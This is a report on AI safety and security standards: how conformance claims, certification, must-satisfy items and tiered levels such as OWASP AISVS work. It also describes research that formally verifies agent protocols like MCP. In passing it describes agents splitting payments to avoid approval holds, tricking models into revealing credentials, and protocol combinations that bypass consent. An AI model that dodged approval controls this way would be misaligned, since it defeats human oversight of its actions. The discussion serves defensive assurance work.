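# Compliance checklists for AI safety standards and how their conformance claims can be verified

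## What a conformance claim is and who can make one

A conformance claim is a public or contractual statement that a named system or organisation meets a named standard, at a stated level if the standard has levels. Makers of machinery, food and medical devices have published such claims for decades. Companies that build or sell AI systems now make them too, mostly about safety and security. These claims are usually based on comparing the system or company with a checklist, which is a set of requirements, some or all of them mandatory. Companies make such claims under ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work), AIUC-1 (a certification scheme for AI agents, which are systems that take actions themselves to carry out tasks) and the technical standards that support the EU's AI Act.

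A claim such as "Our agent is certified to Level 2 of standard X" leaves out details a buyer needs in order to rely on it. It doesn't specify the edition of X, and requirements change between editions. "Our agent" might mean the product as sold, one configuration of it, or the company's process for building it, and the supplier may have replaced the underlying AI model since the check. The claim also omits who did the check, when they did it, and when the certificate expires. "Level 2" is ambiguous too, because a higher level adds requirements in some standards but means a more thorough check of the same requirements in others.

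### The vocabulary of checking

Most of the terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many standards jointly. In this report, a standard is a published document that sets out the requirements, or items, that a product, organisation or person has to meet. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard better known by its number, 17000, defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated" and allows it to be detailed or general. An instruction to log every action an agent takes and an instruction to manage risk appropriately both qualify. A checker can verify the logging requirement by reading the logs, but has to use judgement to decide whether risk is managed appropriately.

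Conformity assessment is the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The object of assessment can be a product, service, data, design, person, organisation or even a claim. Someone first collects information by testing or auditing, and a reviewer then considers whether that information is good enough. A decision follows, which can go against the applicant, and a statement of conformity is issued only after that. Every statement has a scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics it covers. According to ISO/IEC, the statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

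The vocabulary has no entry for "conformity" itself. The 2004 edition used "compliance" to mean the act of doing what is required, so a company complies by making its product conform. ISO/IEC removed that explanation in 2020, and people rarely distinguish the two words in ordinary usage.

The name of a conformance statement depends on who did the checking. When a supplier vouches for its own product or organisation, the statement is a self-declaration. ISO/IEC calls the activity behind it first-party, even if the supplier hires an outside consultant, as long as the supplier controls the consultant's work. "Reviewed by external experts" can therefore describe a self-declaration. Self-declarations are legitimate, and ISO/IEC 17050-1, the *Conformity assessment* standard for suppliers' declarations, requires them to include a unique identifier, the issuer's name and contact details, a description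 of the object, the list of standards, the date and place of issue, an authorised signature and any limitations. A buyer learns more from a declaration that includes all of these than from the sentence about Level 2.

In a customer audit, the buyer or someone working for the buyer checks conformance. ISO/IEC calls this second-party, a term that also covers checks by regulators and consumer groups, because they represent the people who will use the product. ISO/IEC's vocabulary has no special word for a statement that results from such an audit.

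Certification is a statement by a third party, a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. By this definition, "self-certified" is a contradiction. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which was the worldwide association of accreditation bodies until the end of 2025, hosted an article titled *Self certification is not a real thing*.

Accreditation is a third-party statement that a certification body, laboratory or inspection body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. It applies to the checker, so an AI company that calls its product "accredited" is using the wrong word. The term can be ambiguous even when applied to an auditor. ISO/IEC allows an accreditation body to derive its authority from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the scheme. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024),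 a technical report by the European standards organisations on assessing AI, uses the narrower definition from EU law, under which only a national accreditation body can accredit. An "accredited auditor" of an AI product may therefore have passed a national body's assessment, or may only have the approval of the organisation that wrote the checklist.

### From standard-setter to buyer

These roles form a chain. The table shows the chain for one example, a certificate for an AI management system (the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work).

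| Link | What it does | Rules it works under |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter (here ISO and IEC) | Writes and publishes the standard | Its own drafting and voting procedures |
| Accreditation body (in the UK, UKAS) | Assesses whether certification bodies are competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| Certification body | Audits the supplier and issues the certificate | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
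| Supplier | Runs the management system and publishes the claim | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Buyer | Decides whether the certificate covers what it is buying | Its own purchasing rules |

ISO sets standards but takes no part in checking whether companies meet them. It certifies nobody and lets nobody use its logo in connection with certification, so no company is "certified by ISO". As ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains, the certification body, usually a private firm, issues the certificate under its own name and logo but cites the number of the ISO standard, and readers mistakenly assume that ISO issued it. The certification body is responsible for the certificate.

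Under a mutual recognition arrangement, teams of peers evaluate each accreditation body against ISO/IEC 17011, and members then accept results from each other's territories. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over this work from both the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories. Existing accreditations carried over, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

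A supplier can use a certification body that isn't accredited. ISO says that accreditation is not compulsory and that a body without it may still be reputable. A buyer can look up an accredited certificate in CertSearch, a public database, or ask the accreditation body about it. If the certificate is unaccredited, the buyer has to rely on what the certification body chooses to disclose.

Certification bodies try to control how customers describe their certificates. Amtivo's *Rules on claims you can make regarding certification* gives a model sentence in which the company names the standard and the certification body (British Assessment Bureau) and states that UKAS has accredited that body. Unlike the Level 2 claim, this sentence identifies who checked, but it still gives no date or scope.

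### Management systems, products and people

Certification bodies work under different rules for different objects, and much of the trouble with AI claims comes from running the objects together.

A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its processes. ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs the bodies that issue it. A product certificate covers what the customer receives, and its issuers work under ISO/IEC 17065, which also applies to services and processes. CEN and CENELEC identified ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. Certificates can also cover people, under ISO/IEC 17024, and procedures, such as a method for auditing an algorithm for bias. A company can truthfully advertise certified staff and a certified management system even if nobody outside the company has examined the AI system it sells.

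The limits of a management-system certificate are easiest to see in older fields. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, which covers the best-known such standard, for quality management, says that a certificate holder should understand its customers' requirements, specify its product accordingly, monitor the result and correct what goes wrong. The certificate does not show that every product will conform, that the product is better than a competitor's, or that anyone has certified the product itself against any standard. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, on food safety, says that certification does not mean a producer will never have to recall food. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, warns clients that a certification mark on a web page showing a product may need an added statement about what the mark covers.

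The gap arises because the auditor examines the developer's procedures. Suppose a management-system standard requires an AI developer to set a limit on harmful outputs, test against it and review the results. An auditor can confirm that a limit exists, that somebody ran the tests and that managers met to discuss the results. Two developers could both pass even if one's limit were ten times the other's. A buyer would learn from the audit that each developer follows its own procedure, but would learn little about how often either system produces something harmful.

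European officials saw the same problem when they looked for standards to support the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, observed that existing international work on AI tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using the technology. The Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company can manage its legal and reputational risks well and still sell a system that treats some applicants unfairly, so the brief asked for standards focused on the system and product.

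Process evidence is useful for assessing software. CEN and CENELEC report that, under the former European medical device directives, assessors expected any maker of a device containing software to have its full quality system assessed, even where the law offered routes based on checking the product. The assessors reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so assurance has to come partly from how the maker develops the software and monitors it after sale. That argument applies at least as strongly to an AI agent, which faces an open-ended range of instructions. It supports assessing both the process and the product, and a management-system certificate alone covers only the process.

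### A checklist as an aid and as proof

The same checklist can serve two purposes. An engineering team may go through a security checklist before a release to avoid forgetting anything. The team can skip items that seem irrelevant, reword them and throw the list away afterwards, and the list will still have been useful if it prompts someone to fix a fault.

Those freedoms become defects once a supplier shows the completed list to an outsider as proof. The outsider needs to know that the requirements were fixed before the check began, which is part of ISO/IEC's definition of an audit, and that evidence supports each tick. A team that ticked its boxes informally has extra work to do before it can give the list to a customer as proof. The list's wording also has to support the claim. In a brief on the AI Act, the Joint Research Centre noted that documents containing only guidance and recommendations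 cannot give a presumption of conformity. Under this EU rule, a product that meets an officially cited standard counts as meeting the matching legal requirements until somebody shows otherwise. The brief also warned against standards with too many requirements, particularly abstract ones.

ISO/IEC reserves "verification" for confirming claims about things that have already happened, and uses "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A claim that an agent passed certain tests in June can therefore be verified, but the claim the buyer cares about, that the agent will behave safely in their call centre, can at best be validated as plausible.

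Buyers want outside proof because few have the staff to test an AI system, and fewer have access to its training data or internal workings. In other industries, purchasers already use ISO 9001 certification to choose suppliers and to decide who may bid for contracts. Insurers have a related difficulty, since they must price cover for losses from a new kind of agent before they have much claims history. ISO's guidance on writing standards suitable for conformity assessment, which is not specific to AI, lists insurers among its users, along with regulators and purchasers. The AI Act requires conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, and part of the appeal for regulators is that agreed standards save officials from having to work out what "robust" or "accurate" requires for each product.

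### What the UK government found missing

Demand for proof does not ensure that enough people can provide it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a useful account of this gap, though it was also meant to promote the industry. It counted over 524 companies selling AI assurance (measuring and checking whether AI systems are trustworthy) in the UK, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that the market could reach over £18.8 billion by 2035. The government's 2024 market study had put the 2035 potential at over £6.53 billion, and the difference between the two estimates suggests treating both as hopes.

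The diagnosis is better supported than the projections. The government named four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. On quality, it found that certificates of competence in AI assurance were available, but it had difficulty judging how good they were, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Customers therefore had no recognised certificate to help them identify a qualified checker. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

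Skilled auditors were scarce because the job combines machine learning, law, governance and knowledge of the relevant sector, and no clear training route led to it. Firms trained their auditors in-house. Access to information was another obstacle. An auditor may need training data, model parameters, monitoring records or management documents that a client prefers to keep confidential, and some clients had never recorded the information in a form they could hand over. Innovation was difficult because AI capabilities were changing faster than test methods, and developers and assurance firms had few places to work together on new methods.

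The UK government considered three remedies: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms. It judged the market too immature to get the full benefits of process certification or accreditation. Certifying a process fixes it in place while good practice is still changing, and may imply a consensus that does not exist. It can also be slow and expensive. In a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms avoided it because of the cost. There were also too few standards to accredit firms against, although UKAS was already running a pilot for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

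That left professional certification or registration as the first step, probably starting with auditors. The government promised a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products themselves.

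## How a must-satisfy item works

A must-satisfy item is a requirement in a standard that a supplier has to meet, because failing it is enough on its own to defeat the conformance claim. Standards usually mark such items with "must" or "shall", but standards bodies define these words differently, so a reader has to know whose drafting rules apply before working out what a supplier is obliged to do.

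### "Must", "should", "may" and "shall"

The best-known definitions come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical rules in documents called RFCs. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines "MUST" as an absolute requirement, with "REQUIRED" and "SHALL" as synonyms. "SHOULD" means a developer may have valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the consequences first. "MAY" marks an item as optional.

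"SHOULD" is therefore stronger than it sounds. A developer can skip such an item and still follow the document, but only after considering it carefully. An auditor can't check this unless the developer wrote the reasoning down.

Bradner told authors to use these words sparingly, only where systems need them to work together or where they limit harmful behaviour. Authors were not to use them to impose a method unless interoperation required it. Bradner also asked authors to explain how ignoring an item could affect security, because the effects can be subtle and most developers were not part of the discussions that produced the item.

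The 1997 document noted only that authors "often" capitalise the words, which left readers unsure about a lower-case "must". Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, clarified that the special meanings apply only in capitals. Leiba added that much binding text uses none of the key words, so a supplier can't build a complete checklist by searching a document for "MUST". The guidelines of OASIS, a consortium that publishes information technology standards, discuss a passage containing both forms. The lower-case "must" describes the authors' aim, and the capitalised ones state what software has to do to conform. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, a specification for how AI agents prove who they are, also adopts the IETF wording.

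ISO and IEC use "shall" for requirements. Their drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021) tell committees not to use "must" instead, because that word is reserved for constraints from outside the document. For example, fish must keep a balance of salt and water in their bodies to stay healthy. The rules also define a requirement more strictly than the vocabulary standard does, as setting objectively verifiable criteria that anyone claiming conformance has to meet without deviation.

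| Force | IETF wording | ISO and IEC wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | MUST, REQUIRED, SHALL | shall |
| Recommended | SHOULD, RECOMMENDED | should |
| Optional or permitted | MAY, OPTIONAL | may |
| A fact or law outside the document | No special word | must |

Recommendations can still matter in court. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warned that judges and contractual partners might expect a company to have known and followed the non-mandatory content of a standard. They advised committees to decide clearly whether a provision is necessary and to consider dropping it if it isn't.

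### The parts of an item

An invented item might read, "When an agent requests a payment above £500, the payment service MUST hold the request until a named employee approves it." Its subject is the payment service, its condition is a request above £500, and its pass criterion is that the service holds the request until a named employee approves it. The item does not include a verification step, the check that shows whether the criterion is met. A tester could submit a request for £501 to see whether the hold works today for that kind of request, or read three months of payment logs to see whether it worked for the requests that customers actually made.

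Small differences in an item's wording can change what a pass shows. An agent that splits a £900 payment into two of £450 doesn't trigger the condition, so the item still passes. If the subject were "the company" instead of "the payment service", a written policy telling staff to approve large payments might be enough to pass.

The pass criterion causes the most trouble. ISO/IEC forbids phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective, and it tells committees to leave out any requirement that nobody can verify. It also forbids requirements on a product's reliability or lifetime if no known test can check them in a reasonably short time. This is a problem for AI safety because a buyer would like a requirement that an agent take no harmful action during a year of use, and no short test can establish that. A committee that follows the rule has to write a requirement for something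 related that an auditor can check, such as the approval step.

Committees also have to choose between specifying a design and specifying a result. ISO/IEC prefers results wherever possible, though it concedes that performance requirements can lead to long and expensive testing. In its example of a table, a design requirement would call for four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would set stability and strength criteria. For an AI agent, a design item would require an input filter, while a performance item would require the agent to resist a stated share of the attacks in a named test set.

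A supplier can make verification easier by recording which mechanism meets which item. Singla's proposed identity protocol for AI agents requires such a record from anyone who also claims to meet the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The record must cover the supplier's actual authenticators, key management and logging, among other things. Following the protocol does not establish conformance with the guidelines.

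### One failure defeats the claim

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a conformance claim holds only if every applicable mandatory item passes. The US Defense Department's cybersecurity scheme for contractors, CMMC, works broadly this way. DARPA (2026), the department's research agency, tells bidders that when a solicitation specifies CMMC, they must meet all of its requirements before the award.

If the checklist were scored instead, a supplier that met 64 of 65 items would get 98%, even if the missing item was the one that stops the agent from emptying a customer's bank account. Weighting the items helps, but a high enough total elsewhere can still outweigh a critical failure. The all-or-nothing rule prevents this, but it treats every failure alike, so a supplier with one unsigned training record fails just as a supplier with no control over payments does.

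Meeting every mandatory item is also harder than it looks. Suppose a standard has 65 mandatory items and a careful supplier has a 99% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The supplier's chance of meeting all 65 is 0.99^65, or about 52%. To have a 95% chance of meeting them all, it would need about a 99.92% chance on each item.

Auditors often check a sample of the items. If only one of the 65 items fails and the auditor picks 10 at random, the chance of finding the failure is about 15%. A better than even chance would require checking 33 items. With two failures, a sample of 10 catches at least one about 29% of the time, and with five failures about 58%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises any failure in the sample and that the supplier has no influence over which items are picked. An auditor who deliberately picks the items most likely to fail can do better.

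Passing every item in an audit sample is weak evidence that a supplier meets every item on the checklist. In this example, the supplier had a 52% chance of meeting them all before the audit. After 10 items pass, 55 remain unchecked, and the chance that the supplier meets all of those is only about 58%.

Real failures are rarely independent, because one identity system or one overworked security team may support many items. Suppose the 65 items fall into 13 groups of five, and the items in each group pass or fail together. Each item still has a 99% chance of passing, but the chance that all 65 pass rises to about 88%, because only 13 things can go wrong. Failures are also easier to find, because one broken group produces five failing items, and a sample of 10 will include at least one of them about 58% of the time. But several protections then fail at once, possibly including one meant to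 catch the failure of another.

The 52% figure depends on the assumption that items fail independently. With the same 99% for each item, the chance that every item passes could be as high as 99%, if they all pass or fail together, or as low as 35%, if no two failures ever occur together. A supplier or auditor who quotes a single probability for the whole list needs to explain how the failures are related.

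### A ten-year schedule would pass

Version 1.0 of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 requirements. It is published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that produces free guidance on software security. If a system had a 99% chance of meeting each requirement, and failures were independent, it would meet all 191 about one time in seven. One example, item v1.0-C9.4.3, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule."

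Identity credentials are the keys and tokens an agent uses to prove its identity to other software. Rotating them means replacing them so that stolen copies stop working. The label C9.4.3 places the item in chapter 9, on agents, and section 4, on identity. OWASP recommends citing the version number with the label because labels may change between versions, and a label without one refers to the latest version. The meaning of a contract that cites only "C9.4.3" could therefore change when OWASP publishes an update.

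The requirement becomes mandatory when a supplier claims an AISVS level that includes it, even though its wording has no "must" or "shall". It opens with "Verify that", an instruction to the checker. OWASP maintains a separate wiki that explains how to verify every requirement, with audit steps, tools and evidence to collect.

OWASP wants each requirement to be "verifiable, testable, and implementable" and, according to a draft preface to the standard, excludes subjective or aspirational guidance. C9.4.3 meets that aim, because an auditor can ask for the rotation schedule and check each credential's issue date against it. But a supplier whose schedule replaces credentials every ten years would also pass. If the product launched last year, no rotation would have happened yet, and the auditor could check only the setting that schedules one. Even an auditor who considers ten years absurd could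 not fail the supplier, because nothing in the item's wording rules it out.

The length of the schedule greatly affects security. NIST reports that the loss and misuse of static and long-lived tokens have caused many substantial security incidents, and that people often leave agents' credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. Someone who finds a key in an old log can use it until the owner replaces or cancels it. Singla's protocol gives every token a mandatory lifetime, so it expires even if nobody remembers to rotate it, but the protection still depends on how long that lifetime is.

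An item can be checkable without being demanding, as C9.4.3 is. "Agents must be safe from credential theft" is demanding, but no auditor could confirm it. "Replace every agent credential within 24 hours of issue" is both checkable and demanding. Committees probably drift towards items like C9.4.3 because members can agree more easily that a schedule should exist than on a number. They also have a legitimate reason to leave the number out, since an internal scheduling tool and an agent that controls a power station need different limits.

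US government standards use organisation-defined parameters, which Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, describes as fill-in-the-blank options within a requirement. They appear in the third revision of NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. NIST leaves the values blank, and the Defense Department issued its own in April 2025. Under one of these values, according to CompliancePoint's *Organization-Defined Parameters for NIST 800-171 r3*, contractors must disable inactive accounts within 90 days. An auditor can check whether a contractor meets that limit, and the contractor can't choose a longer one.

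A requirement that leaves a value blank works only if the right party sets that value. In DoD CIO's *Comment Template for Initial Public Draft of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3* (2023), the department's CMMC office objected that the text would be "neither a standard nor scalable" if each agency could set its own values for its own contracts. DoD CIO (2024) later preferred to let contractors choose, and suggested that NIST publish a range of acceptable values if it worried about bad choices. The department settled the question for its own contractors by setting values in 2025, although DARPA reported in January 2026 that CMMC was still using the second revision.

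C9.4.3 would be better if OWASP set a maximum interval for each level or the buyer wrote one into the contract. At the very least, the supplier should have to publish its interval. ISO/IEC's drafting rules already require suppliers to state their choice on a label or in an accompanying document when a standard lets them choose a characteristic freely. For complex products, ISO/IEC prefers a list of performance data to an exhaustive set of requirements, but it does not accept that approach for health and safety.

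### Turning written clauses into tests

Much of the work of checking an item is deciding what its words require. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) partly automates this for agent protocols, the rules AI agents follow when they call tools or pass work to each other. Its main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month.

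Zheng and Zhang first collected everything that defines a protocol, including prose, data formats, diagrams and reference software, and ranked these sources by authority, with the binding prose at the top. They then extracted every clause that affects behaviour, safety or trust, and found 37 in eight MCP documents. For each clause, they recorded its force (MUST, SHOULD, MAY or not specified), its source, who has to act, and whether it was ambiguous. They converted the clauses into structured records that also list what triggers an action and what has to be true beforehand, much like the subject and condition of the payment item.

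Software then translated the records into TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system changes state. A program called a model checker explored every state that a small version of the system could reach. When it found a state that broke a rule, it produced the steps leading there, and the researchers replayed them against real software. How each rule was treated depended on the wording of the original clause.

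| Wording in the protocol | What the clause became | What a failure means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUST | A condition that has to hold in every reachable state | The software does not conform | MCP servers must sanitise tool outputs, but the reference kit does no sanitising |
| SHOULD | A hardening check | A recommended protection is missing | MCP servers should enforce token expiry and rotation |
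| Silence | A finding that the protocol is underspecified | The protocol has a gap | A2A, a protocol for delegating work between agents, sets no limits on what an agent may delegate |

The sanitising example is a clear failure because the kit does no filtering. If it did some, a tester would have to decide how much is enough, and the word "sanitise" alone doesn't specify that for text that a language model will read.

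Where two sources conflicted, Zheng and Zhang recorded the conflict instead of choosing one reading. If a rule broke only because the documents failed to determine what should happen, they gave the verdict "AMBIGUITY-FAIL", which is a finding about the document rather than the software. They used "MODEL-FAIL" for errors they had introduced in translation. The Agent Negotiation Protocol, which exists only as a white paper, had the highest proportion of ambiguity verdicts. A human auditor with a deadline may pick an interpretation, and a buyer reading the certificate would not know that the auditor had made a choice.

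The researchers found 33 violations when they checked five protocols against 11 security principles. They devised the principles themselves, so the total counts both broken rules and missing protections that the protocols never promised. They ran 42 tests on live software but have withheld the detailed findings while they notify the maintainers. The models had only two or three agents and two capabilities, so a rule that held in them could still fail in a larger system. Extracting the clauses still depended on human interpretation.

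They modelled five combinations of protocols and checked 21 conditions, of which 20 failed. None of the failures could be detected by examining the protocols one at a time. In one pattern, an action that needs the user's consent under one protocol goes through another that has no consent step. Under the all-or-nothing rule, two components could therefore each pass every item on their own lists and still be unsafe together, unless some item covers the connection between them.

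### Passing without meeting the item

Most schemes allow exceptions to the all-or-nothing rule because suppliers would otherwise fail for irrelevant or trivial reasons, but each exception changes what a pass means.

A supplier can argue that an item is not applicable. For example, it is reasonable to drop an item about approving payments if the agent has no way to make them. But applicability depends on the scope, which the supplier usually drafts. A company could assign payments to a separate billing agent, leave that agent out of the scope and truthfully mark the item as not applicable. A supplier that excludes 20 of the 65 items also raises its chance of a clean result from 52% to about 64% without improving anything. A buyer therefore needs to see the exclusions and the reasons for them, which under ISO/IEC 42001 belong in the Statement of Applicability.

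A compensating control is a different safeguard that serves the same purpose. Instead of holding each payment above £500 for approval, a supplier might cap the agent's total spending at £500 a day. This could be safer than the original, since it also stops the agent from splitting a large payment into small ones. But the auditor has to judge whether the substitute achieves the item's purpose, which many items leave out. Bradner's advice to explain the security implications of each item helps, because the auditor can compare the substitute with that explanation. If the supplier alone decides whether the substitute is good enough, the "MUST" is in effect a "SHOULD".

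Deferred repair lets a supplier pass, or pass provisionally, by promising to fix a failed item by a deadline. CMMC's conditional status works this way. Deferral stops a minor defect from holding up a whole contract, but it makes the conformance claim partly about the future. An auditor can verify that a repair plan exists and judge whether it is plausible, but the buyer uses the system without the protection until the repair is finished. The arrangement is tolerable if the scheme bars critical items from deferral and withdraws the pass if the supplier misses the deadline. If suppliers can keep renewing the deadline, the item is no longer mandatory.

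A supplier can use all of these exceptions honestly and still mislead buyers by announcing that it "passed all 65 items". It would inform buyers far better by saying that it met 58 items as written, excluded four, met two through substitutes and had until March to fix the last one.

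## How tiers build on one another

Many standards sort their requirements into levels, so that the maker of a low-risk product doesn't have to meet every one. The levels are usually cumulative, so each includes all the requirements of the levels below it and adds more. A system holds the highest level whose requirements it meets in full. CMMC's levels are cumulative, and so are those of WCAG, the main guidelines on making websites accessible.

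Nesting saves buyers from comparing the lists for different levels. A bank that asks for Level 1 can accept a Level 2 product, because Level 2 includes every Level 1 requirement.

### One failure at the bottom

Suppose a standard has 40 items at Level 1, 30 more at Level 2 and 20 more at Level 3. A Level 2 claim then covers 70 items, and a Level 3 claim covers all 90. The all-or-nothing rule applies at each level.

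| Items passed | Items failed | Level held |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | One Level 3 item | Level 2 |
| 89 | One Level 2 item | Level 1 |
| 89 | One Level 1 item | None |
| 40 | Every Level 2 and Level 3 item | Level 1 |

A system that passes 89 items can rank below one that passes 40. If a supplier fails exactly one of the 90 items, and each is equally likely to be the one it fails, it has a 44% chance of receiving no level.

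This result is easiest to defend where higher-level items depend on lower-level ones, as they do in OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a draft chapter of AISVS that predates version 1.0. A Level 1 item requires an agent to wait for human approval before any privileged or irreversible action, such as transferring money. Level 2 items require each approval to work only once and to be cryptographically tied to the exact action. A system with the Level 2 protections but no Level 1 gate would secure its approvals but act without waiting for them. The rule also stops a supplier from skipping an expensive basic control and making up the total with cheap items from higher levels.

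Other items have no such dependence. In the same draft, Level 1 requires time limits on an agent's tools and a log of their enforcement, while Level 2 requires keeping passwords out of the text that the model reads. A system that protects its passwords and enforces its time limits but doesn't log the enforcement therefore has no level. Most buyers would still be safer with it than with a Level 1 system that leaves its passwords where an attacker could trick the model into revealing them, which Level 1 allows.

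The rule also gives suppliers little reason to make partial improvements. A company that holds Level 1 and meets 15 of the next 30 items gets no credit for them.

Luck also affects which level a supplier reaches. A supplier that attempts all 90 items, with an independent 99% chance of passing each, has about a 40% chance of reaching Level 3, a 26% chance of stopping at Level 1 or 2, and a 33% chance of getting no level. Among careful suppliers, the level therefore depends partly on which few items they happen to fail. This makes a cumulative level a reasonable minimum for a tender but a poor way to rank products, and a buyer comparing two products needs to see the failed items as well.

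### OWASP's levels for AI security

OWASP gives each of the 191 requirements in AISVS 1.0 a level from 1 to 3. The standard's 12 chapters cover topics from training data to monitoring.

| Level | Controls | Where OWASP recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline | All AI applications, including internal tools and low-risk systems |
| 2 | Standard protection for sensitive data or consequential decisions | Production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data |
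| 3 | Advanced protection against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets and regulated industries |

OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, but leaves each organisation to choose a target based on its own view of the risk. The categories overlap. For example, a bank's internal tool for summarising documents could fall under Level 1 because it is internal, or Level 3 because banking is a regulated industry. A buyer should therefore ask why the supplier chose its level.

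Even Level 3 covers only part of a system's security. In a draft preface, OWASP says that AISVS leaves general application security to an older standard, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), and that organisations should apply both. An AI product that meets every AISVS requirement could still let an attacker read its customer database through an ordinary flaw in a web form.

ASVS is also the model for AISVS. ASVS 4.0, from 2019, introduced tiered levels, according to *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, a summary by the software architecture project arc42. The version 4 tables have a column for each of three levels, so one item can belong to several. For example, an item on monitoring for unusual business activity has a cross under both Level 2 and Level 3. A supplier aiming for Level 3 can find all its requirements in the Level 3 column.

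The AISVS draft gives each item a single number instead, so a reader needs a rule for combining the levels. Neither OWASP's overview of version 1.0 nor the draft preface states one. The overview does say that every AI system should implement Level 1 controls, so they also apply at Levels 2 and 3, but it doesn't say that Level 2 controls apply at Level 3. The cumulative reading is still much more likely, given the standard's model and how odd it would be if an advanced system could skip the standard controls. A contract can remove the doubt by requiring "every item marked 1 or 2" instead of "Level 2".

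The levels also differ in how many items they add. OWASP's overview gives the total of 191 without a breakdown, but the draft chapter on agents has 12 items at Level 1, 22 at Level 2 and 11 at Level 3. If the levels are cumulative, a supplier must meet 12 items for Level 1, 34 for Level 2 and all 45 for Level 3. These proportions may not hold for the released standard, because OWASP cut the number of chapters from 14 to 12 and renumbered items before publishing it.

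The requirement to rotate agents' credentials was among those that changed. The draft placed it at Level 3, so an agent could reach Level 2 without ever rotating its keys. The draft also required rotation when there were signs of compromise, and rapid cancellation of the affected credentials. The released C9.4.3 mentions only rotation on a defined schedule.

OWASP doesn't award any of these levels. Its *Assessment and Certification*, part of a related standard for large language models, states that OWASP "does not currently certify any vendors, verifiers or software". Other organisations may sell assurance against the standard if they don't claim official OWASP certification, and OWASP tells buyers to be cautious about any trust mark. OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard 4.0.3* (2021) also has a section on certifications and trust marks.

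Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, written for the assurance company LRQA, recommends Level 2 as the default for production systems and suggests using AISVS results as evidence for auditors and customers. A supplier assessed this way could truthfully say that a named firm had assessed it against AISVS Level 2, but a claim to be "OWASP-certified" would be false.

### Levels in two newer specifications

The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM) is an open specification for the record an AI system keeps of each answer, so that a reviewer can see what the answer was based on. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) defines six cumulative levels and states the limits of each.

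| Level | What the system has to record | What the level does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| KLM-0, Declared | A structured record that marks how the system obtained each value and gives a reason for any missing one | That the answer is correct or has support |
| KLM-1, Traceable | Inputs and key events, including the model version and the documents retrieved | That those documents support the answer or influenced it |
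| KLM-2, Grounded | Links between claims and evidence | That the evidence really supports the claims |
| KLM-3, Reflective | Separate accounts of the system's confidence and of the policies applied | That the policies are sound or lawful |
| KLM-4, Attributable | Links from each assessment to the thing it assesses | A complete causal explanation of the model's reasoning |
| KLM-5, Verifiable | Properties that an outsider can check | That the answer is true or that the evidence is still available |

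Few schemes publish anything like the right-hand column, and it would be worth copying. At the "KLM-5 Verifiable" level, an outsider can check the integrity of the record, but this doesn't establish that the recorded answers are correct. A buyer could easily take the name to mean that somebody can verify the answers.

The order of the levels also matters here. Suppose a system keeps records that link claims to evidence and that any outsider can check, but it doesn't separate the model's stated confidence from the confidence that the evidence supports. It fails KLM-3 and stays at KLM-2. An auditor might value the outside check far more than the confidence figures, but that check doesn't raise the system's level.

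Ozturk and Aydiner also distinguish showing that a system can meet a level from showing that it does so in use. A few sample records that pass the checks are enough to prove the capability, but to claim an operating level, a supplier needs evidence that the records its system produces consistently meet it. In their own software, for example, a sample record signed with a test key passed the acceptance checks, but one view of a production record passed only one of six checks and failed three, and the other two weren't measured. They don't assign their software a level.

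A KLM claim must also include the versions of the specification's schema, formulas and tests, who did the evaluation, and whether the evaluator is independent of the developer. Ozturk and Aydiner are from Nage AI, which maintains the specification and develops the main software that implements it. They acknowledge the conflict of interest and stress that KLM is not a certificate.

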